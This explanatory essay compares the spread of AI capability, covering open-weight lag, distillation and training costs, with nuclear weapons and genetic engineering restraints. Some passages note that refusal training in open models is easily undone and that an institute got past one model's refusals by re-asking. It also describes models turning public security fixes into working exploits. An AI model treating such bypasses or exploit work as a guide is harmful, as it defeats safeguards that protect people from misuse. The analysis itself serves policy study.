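Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. On 5 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other leading open models include GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The French company Mistral released the weights of the main European contender, Mistral Large 4, at about the same time as Moonshot's release.

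Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models on some tasks and well behind on others. A table in IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists Kimi's score as 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, Kimi scored 74.7 and Astra scored 100. Kimi ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions of people using AI systems for real work.

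Newer closed models soon followed those rivals. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in the same fortnight, is also closed, although Alibaba has published the weights of many earlier models.

People who can download a model can't always run it, either. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 calculates that its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far too much for a home computer. A user has to buy or rent a rack of expensive chips. Smaller models eventually make up for part of this limitation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

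In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 its estimate was three months. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* reports that Hugging Face puts the lag at two to five months. Chinese models as a group, open and closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

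These figures measure how long ago a closed model had reached the level of the best open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains why measuring in months can make the gap sound small. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a wider gap in ability.

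Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. They note that developers can raise a score by training on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its widely used index so that developers can't train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

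The lag between open and closed models matters most for skills that can do harm. In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and got as far on the simulated network as one released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing.

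It warned against projecting this forward, because in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and no open model had yet had time to match them. In October Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, a newer open model, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the lag has grown.

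### Learning from another model's answers

One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which developers send many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and train their own model to produce similar answers. An early case is Alpaca, which a Stanford team trained on 52,000 examples it had generated with an OpenAI model. Distillation can spread some of a closed model's ability even though its weights never leave the company's servers.

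Distillation doesn't take a huge amount of text. Epoch AI says developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. NDTV reports that American officials have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

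But a small student model can't learn everything from its teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published the results. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and poorly on others. Epoch AI adds that, to get good reasoning, a developer usually still has to run large-scale training in which the model learns by trial and error.

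Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Copying published ideas doesn't make up for it either, because the leaders read the same papers, and a copied idea still needs a new training run that may take three months.

A closed developer can also limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to customers it trusts, although this reduces its revenue and deprives honest customers of a useful product. The spread of a closed model's abilities therefore depends partly on what its owner decides to sell and to whom.

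### The falling price of a fixed capability

Even without leaks or distillation, a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach every year. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations, and algorithms become more efficient, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same result. They write the relation as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. Over time, both functions give more output for the same input.

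In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years. The actual price of training one standard image classifier fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200, so the rates are about right.

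A similar calculation for GPT-4 gives an idea of how fast a once-exclusive ability spreads. Suppose training GPT-4 in 2023 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. After three years, reaching the same capability would take 1/27 as much compute if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 1/216 as much if it grew sixfold each year.

We can convert this to dollars by assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its advertised maximum, and rents for $2 an hour. One GPU-hour then provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For comparison, we suppose that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year.

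| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's capability, 2023 methods | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $28 million |
| Same capability in 2026, efficiency improving 3 times a year | 7 × 10²³ | 510,000 | $1 million |
| Same capability in 2026, efficiency improving 6 times a year | 9 × 10²² | 64,000 | $130,000 |
| Frontier run in 2026, compute growing 5 times a year | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 billion | $3.5 billion |

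With 1,000 rented chips, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about three weeks at the slower rate of improvement, or in under three days at the faster one. A frontier training run would take almost two centuries on the same chips.

Like DeepSeek's figure, these costs are lower than a real developer would pay, because they cover one successful run and leave out failed attempts, staff and data. They also assume that the developer knows the best methods of 2026, some of which are secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, partly because OpenAI trained it on older chips. However, the table may overstate some costs because it keeps the price of computing constant, although that price tends to fall.

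The frontier figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a 2025 model is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, and its estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It marks both as speculative. Growth of fivefold a year from GPT-4 would put the largest run of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 fits the trend while GPT-5 is far below it. Even a run of Grok 4's size, a fifth of the one in the table, would cost around $700 million at these prices, hundreds of times the cost of reaching GPT-4's level.

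Open models suggest that the efficiency gains are real. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a quarter of GPT-4's total, and it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Matching GPT-4 should therefore take far less than a quarter of its compute. This comparison doesn't show whether 3 or 6 is the better rate, and if Moonshot did distil Claude, some of the apparent efficiency came from compute that Anthropic had paid for.

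### More people reach a given level, and the leaders reach the next one first

Pilz and colleagues name two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

In their example, a company that spends heavily on compute, a smaller company and an individual all benefit from the same improvements. At first none of them can train a model with a certain new ability. After one round of improvements the big spender can, after another the smaller company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the big spender's models do things that the other two still can't match.

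The performance effect explains how the knowledge of AI can spread year after year while a few companies stay ahead. The leaders also stay ahead because they increase their spending faster than anyone else and keep their best methods secret. For the same reasons, if a harmful ability needs a very capable model, it will probably appear first at one of a few companies, giving governments some time to respond before many others have it.

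The pattern has exceptions. Latecomers can catch up completely on tasks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. Similar tools could help design biological weapons, and anyone watching only the biggest spenders would miss them.

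When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who would have had to wait many years for its training to become affordable can use the model the same day.

### Whether a lead of a few months matters

Nobody can take back released weights, but the next frontier model is not common knowledge. The November 2026 releases are good evidence for this. The principles behind GPT-6.2 Astra are widely understood, yet outsiders can't download it, and few organisations could afford to train an equivalent. A company can still decide not to train such a model, a government can inspect one before release, and its owner can shut it down. None of this is possible with a copy of K3.1 Pro on a stranger's server. Companies and governments would lose this control over frontier models if a rival or a foreign state stole the weights, a risk that Pilz and colleagues take seriously, or if a leading developer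 published them.

The best objection is that four months is too short to be useful. Few legislatures can write and pass a law in that time, and regulators need even longer to hire people who can enforce one. If a company discovers that its new model can help attackers break into hospitals, others will soon be able to download a similar model and use it without monitoring. In an October 2026 test that Epoch AI describes, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

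Closed models' lead may also be shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era. In the current era, they say, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They expect every advance to leak out eventually and see the only question as how long it takes. If the halving continued, open models would catch up in two to three months in the next era.

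However, three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on where the analysts draw the boundaries and which models they compare. When they start the current era with GPT-5.2, catching up takes six months. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. It is fair to say the lead is a matter of months, but the evidence that it will disappear is weak.

How much a few months' lag helps depends on what people need to do in that time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but a few months would do little against a new pathogen if a vaccine took a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues more broadly that if closed models are safe and open ones turn out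 to be dangerous, the closed models could use their lead, which it puts at about six months, to warn people and help them prepare. But it says that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue human goals, so the closed models may not be safe.

A society can also prepare before a model exists, for example by requiring testing before release. Such a rule applies to the next model from its first day, whereas lawmakers who start drafting only after a dangerous system appears will be too late. Rules made in advance matter more when the lead is shorter.

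Limiting what developers publish would lengthen the lead, but it would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models. People can run these models privately, adapt them to their own needs and rely on them without fear that a company will withdraw them. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. Both models are small, so a limit on only the most capable systems need not affect them.

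Some open developers try to reduce the danger by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6 percent of them across three tests, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report. The company warns that the protections on its own servers do not come with the weights, so anyone who hosts the model has to supply their own, which a criminal won't do. AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of its tasks, the institute simply asked again a few times.

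Companies decide whether to release open weights, and they sometimes change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote an essay in 2024 called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, but by 2026 Meta was offering its new flagship, Muse Spark, only through its own service. The Chinese company Baidu began releasing open weights after DeepSeek's success. If the few companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them, the lag would grow. But each would give up whatever it gains from openness, and a single company that continued could keep the lag short for everyone.

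The four-month figure measures how quickly open developers match what the leaders have already done. It doesn't show how long they would need to overtake the leaders if the leaders stopped, as some campaigners want. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute would find new methods faster than the leaders do. If the leaders stopped, their followers would probably catch up within months and then slow down, because they would have to run the experiments themselves. Nobody has measured how much they would slow, and that would depend heavily on how many chips they could get.

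## Nuclear weapons, which cannot be uninvented but which few states have

Nobody can take back the knowledge that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Textbooks explain the physics, and dozens of countries have the scientists and the money to attempt a bomb. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. If public knowledge were enough to spread a technology, we would expect many more states to have them.

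### What became public

The US government itself published the first outline of how the atomic bomb was made. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it became known, showed foreign scientists which broad approaches had worked but left out much of the engineering. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that the report contained little about the plutonium bomb.

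The Soviet Union already knew more than that, because in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of it.

Secrecy weakened further over the following decades. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article of conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts that the attempt failed, drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. A student then found a report on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake.

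### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country", whichever state came next. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far such a country could get without access to secret information. It gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes them as having little or no experience of nuclear physics.

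Their task was to produce a "credible" weapon design, with an explosion big enough to matter militarily. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, they could communicate with the committee overseeing the experiment only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression.

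The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, and ended in April 1967 with a design on paper and a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, briefing officials in the style of a television news programme.

People often cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this conclusion is unwarranted. Censors removed most of the technical assessment from the published report, and what remains suggests that the laboratory's reviewers had doubts. Their own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and they thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. The main evidence of success that Wellerstein could find was Dobson recalling, decades later, that a senior colleague had said the bomb would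 have made "a pretty impressive bang".

The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 somewhat weaken his argument. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told officials in the briefings that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department announcement called the design workable. But the evidence for that verdict is still secret, so outsiders can't check it.

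Even a complete success would show less than people often assume. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since he ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. They built nothing, and the report's appendix on costs identified plutonium production as the main expense. It assumed that a real country would need a plutonium plant costing about $60 million, more than $500 million in today's money, and several hundred people to run it.

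### What designers know but can't write down

Frank told the officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) build on this point in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, claiming that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people lose if they stop practising it and have nobody to teach. A long enough halt in design could therefore, in a limited sense, uninvent the weapons.

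The leaders of the Manhattan Project greatly underestimated the work that would remain once they had the physics. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of design. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

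MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results, but they insisted that the programs only approximated reality and that someone had to judge when to trust them. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. A newcomer with relevant training needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

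These people had a motive to stress their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the argument that computers could not replace experience helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority who supported a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important.

Other countries' programmes are a useful check on what designers say about themselves. If written instructions were enough, a country that had them should have finished much faster than the Americans. The Soviet team had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support, and set out to copy the American bomb. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the team's leader asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos and also tried to copy the American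 bomb. It needed five years, and by 1952 its atomic programme employed over 5,000 people besides industrial workers. The bomb it tested was noticeably different from the one it had set out to copy.

Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it. An American official said that having a cookbook design doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Even at Livermore, where staff had access to Los Alamos's written records, the first two tests failed in 1953, although the lab had deliberately tried something new.

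But all of these programmes except Livermore also had to produce their own nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The first tests of the foreign programmes they examined also all seem to have succeeded, which is awkward for their argument. There is good evidence that skill matters, but it doesn't establish that lack of skill was the main obstacle.

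Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Iraq tried something similar in the 1980s, buying much of the equipment for a bomb programme from Western companies. Mackenzie and Spinardi observe in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, that the Iraqis still needed time to learn how to use what they had bought. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had neither solved all the design problems nor made enough material for one bomb.

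A country can build a bomb without recruiting foreign weapons designers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their expertise to states that wanted a bomb. Carrigan (2007) reports in *Learning to build the bomb* that this exodus never happened. Successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, whom they often sent to foreign laboratories for training in civilian nuclear work. Carrigan complains that governments watched for scientists leaving Russia but paid little attention to the Iranians who went there to learn.

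Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined state. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond.

### Whether weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, the skill needed to make them might die with the last designers. Later governments would still have the textbooks and perhaps some old drawings, and they could make the weapons again, but they would have to go through something like the original process of invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. They also call disarmament a political problem more than a technical one.

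The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if the skill of making them were lost probably overstates how hard reinvention would be. On this view, there is no reason to expect that people would recover a lost skill more easily than others first acquired it. But anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it was possible, as the Livermore physicists did, and could buy fast computers and precise machine tools that nobody had in 1943.

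The years since their article appeared also show that a halt to testing alone doesn't come close to uninventing nuclear weapons. The United States ended explosive testing in 1992, but for at least three decades afterwards it maintained its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and its laboratories went on hiring and training people. Uninvention would require the laboratories to close, or turn to other work, and stay that way until their former staff had died.

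*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) broadens the idea from skills to the whole system that produces weapons. A nuclear arsenal lasts only if governments keep paying for it, factories refurbish the warheads, and each generation recruits the next and persuades politicians that the weapons are worth having. If these efforts lapse, the system starts to deteriorate and becomes harder to rebuild every year. On this account, disarmament can be more or less reversible. A state that dismantles its warheads but keeps the components can rearm quickly, while one that also gives up its weapons factories would need much longer.

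Ritchie accepts that nothing can guarantee that a disarmed state will never rearm, since a sufficiently determined state could probably do it, whatever the time and cost. He therefore distinguishes total irreversibility, which is unattainable, from an adequate degree of it. Adequate irreversibility is a sensible standard, but it is untested because no long-established nuclear power has disarmed. He calls his analysis speculative for this reason.

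An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that uninvention is irrelevant because people usually get rid of technologies by abandoning them. People stopped using penny-farthing bicycles and steam cars without forgetting how to make them, which shows that an invention need not stay in use for ever. But riders gave up the penny-farthing because they had something better, whereas the nine nuclear states evidently think that their weapons still protect them.

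### Why the spread stayed small

Most countries have never acquired nuclear weapons, although nobody has disarmed the nuclear powers. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested a nuclear device, Israel almost certainly had weapons, and South Africa was building its first. The total today is still well below 15.

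Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the low number doesn't disprove anyone's theory of technology. Countries that could have built weapons, or had started to, are a better test. Sweden and Switzerland considered a bomb and decided against it. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil, former rivals, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Libya abandoned its secret programme in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

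Several things kept the number down, and no one has found a reliable way to measure their separate effects.

The most basic obstacle is the shortage of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The National Security Archive calls access to it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike information, it can't be downloaded, and a country that wants to produce it needs large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. Controlling the material can therefore limit the spread of weapons, and inspectors can track how much of it there is.

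The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is based on that fact. Almost every country has joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting material from civilian reactors. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty allows the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals, but commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

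Inspections have sometimes failed. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it pursued a bomb, and inspectors discovered the full extent of its programme only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Still, a government that cheats must hide a major industrial project for years, and it risks sanctions or an attack if it is caught.

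Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan were rich and technically advanced and had reason to fear the Soviet Union, but the United States promised to defend them. Washington could also withdraw that protection from an ally that tried to build its own bomb. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so many people have come to regard their use as unthinkable. This taboo makes the weapons less useful to a government that doesn't already have them. It is unclear how much of the restraint comes from the taboo and how much from fear of retaliation.

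Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as evidence for inevitability. This is partly fair, since the weapons did appear and the strongest military powers all have them. But many governments with real enemies decided that a bomb's advantages didn't justify its cost and danger, and most of those decisions have held for decades.

The public had little part in many of these decisions. South Africa's government built its bombs in secret and told its citizens about them in 1993, after it had dismantled them. Nonproliferation is also unequal, since most states are expected to forgo nuclear weapons permanently, while five others have refused to do so. In 2017 a group of states without nuclear weapons responded with a treaty that would ban them for all states, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

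Restraint has also had drawbacks. Ukraine gave up its inherited warheads in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2022. It is doubtful that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons and kept them, but other governments may still conclude that disarming was a mistake. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, so the limit on nuclear weapons there depended partly on force.

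The agreements between the nuclear powers are in worse condition than the barrier against new nuclear states. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. The two countries own most of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who want limits on AI find this history encouraging. Building a frontier model, like building a bomb, requires scarce physical inputs and experienced engineers as well as published theory. In both fields, the leading groups have had to keep rebuilding their organisation and skills to keep their position, so a halt would gradually weaken them.

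The Manhattan Project also shows that a country can race against a rival that isn't racing. The United States built the bomb in the belief that it was competing with Nazi Germany, but Dennis points out that the Germans had decided against a similar project at about the time Roosevelt gave his first approval. The parallel with AI is incomplete because AI companies have real competitors. Still, a government that hears that a rival will build something anyway has good reason to ask for evidence.

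Nuclear weapons are no longer a good comparison for AI once someone has finished a model. A country with one bomb needs more fissile material to make another, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them almost for free. Using the weights also takes little of the developers' skill, whereas Iraq had to learn to use the machines it bought.

AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Distant instruments can detect the tremors and particles from a nuclear test, and inspectors can weigh uranium. A data centre is large and visible, but from the outside a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a harmless model. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, and companies and armies have reasons to refuse.

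The difference in civilian value may matter even more. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without making daily life worse for anyone, and the treaty let them keep the technology's peaceful uses. AI's peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate, since the same model that helps a programmer fix software may help a criminal break into it. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, including for ordinary tasks such as writing emails, and would notice its absence, so a general taboo against it is unlikely. A taboo might still develop against narrower practices that few people would miss, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

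These differences are a much stronger argument against a general ban than against limits on the largest training runs. Such limits would leave existing models in use and would apply at the stage when developers still need thousands of chips in one place, which is where AI most resembles the nuclear industry. That resemblance may weaken, because the computation needed for a given ability falls every year, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb changes little.

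Nonproliferation also began only after several states had nuclear weapons, and it let them keep those weapons. How encouraging this is depends on which danger from AI someone fears. Limiting a powerful system to nine owners would be a great achievement if the danger is misuse by thousands of criminals and small groups, but nine would be far too many if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. The nuclear record offers no example of the world stopping a weapon before anyone had built it.

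## Genetic engineering, where scientists held back from what they could do

The nuclear treaties limited a weapon that already existed. Biologists have tried to stop earlier, before an expected harm occurred and in one case before anyone could cause it.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that such genes might get into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg agreed to wait because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

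By the summer of 1973 other scientists, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had given a bacterium a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Researchers who heard about such work at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he met a small group of scientists, including James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked scientists to pause some experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* explains that the pause covered only the most dangerous experiments.

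Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed it and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Cohen and Boyer's group had already published its method, and many laboratories had the skill to use it, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why scientists complied.

The promised conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days, most participants agreed that the research should resume under strict safeguards. The halt had lasted about seven months.

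In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some work, researchers also had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

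Congress debated several bills but passed none. The guidelines still had force because NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies did not depend on that money, and they took an early interest in the technology. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment both worried scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium.

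The halt ended in regulated use largely because the people who called for it wanted the research to go ahead. They had asked for time to assess a danger, and the guidelines allowed NIH to relax the rules as experience grew. Within a few years scientists had found that the dangers were minimal. NIH loosened the guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, so a permanent ban would have deprived patients of an important treatment. The actual halt delayed some laboratories by a few months and left them paying for better equipment.

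The danger turned out to be small, so we can't tell from this episode whether the scientists would have held back for ten years if the evidence had suggested it was large. Their restraint was already under some strain in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified for the purpose. The team later destroyed the material.

Most of the people who made the decision were restricting their own work. Berg's committee consisted of leading researchers in the field, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls those who met in 1975 "an elite group". Laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had little say. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

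Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the public a say in the decision. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study them. After several months the panel recommended allowing the work with a few safeguards beyond NIH's, and the council made these binding in 1977. (The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong that no local proposal became law.) The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, so involving them delayed the work but did not prevent it.

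### Cloned people and edited embryos

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people realised that someone might try to clone a human. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, a group of European countries signed a protocol against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The safety argument against it was strong, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and many people also thought it wrong to make a child as a copy of someone else.

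Governments found it harder to agree on a worldwide rule. Almost all opposed cloning babies, but some also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and others refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN News Centre, *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered*, 2008). Even without a treaty, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, although the technique has become more feasible. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys.

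The rule against heritable editing has a worse record. Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this cheap enough for a small team. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him for exposing the girls to unknown risks when doctors had safer ways to prevent infection. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

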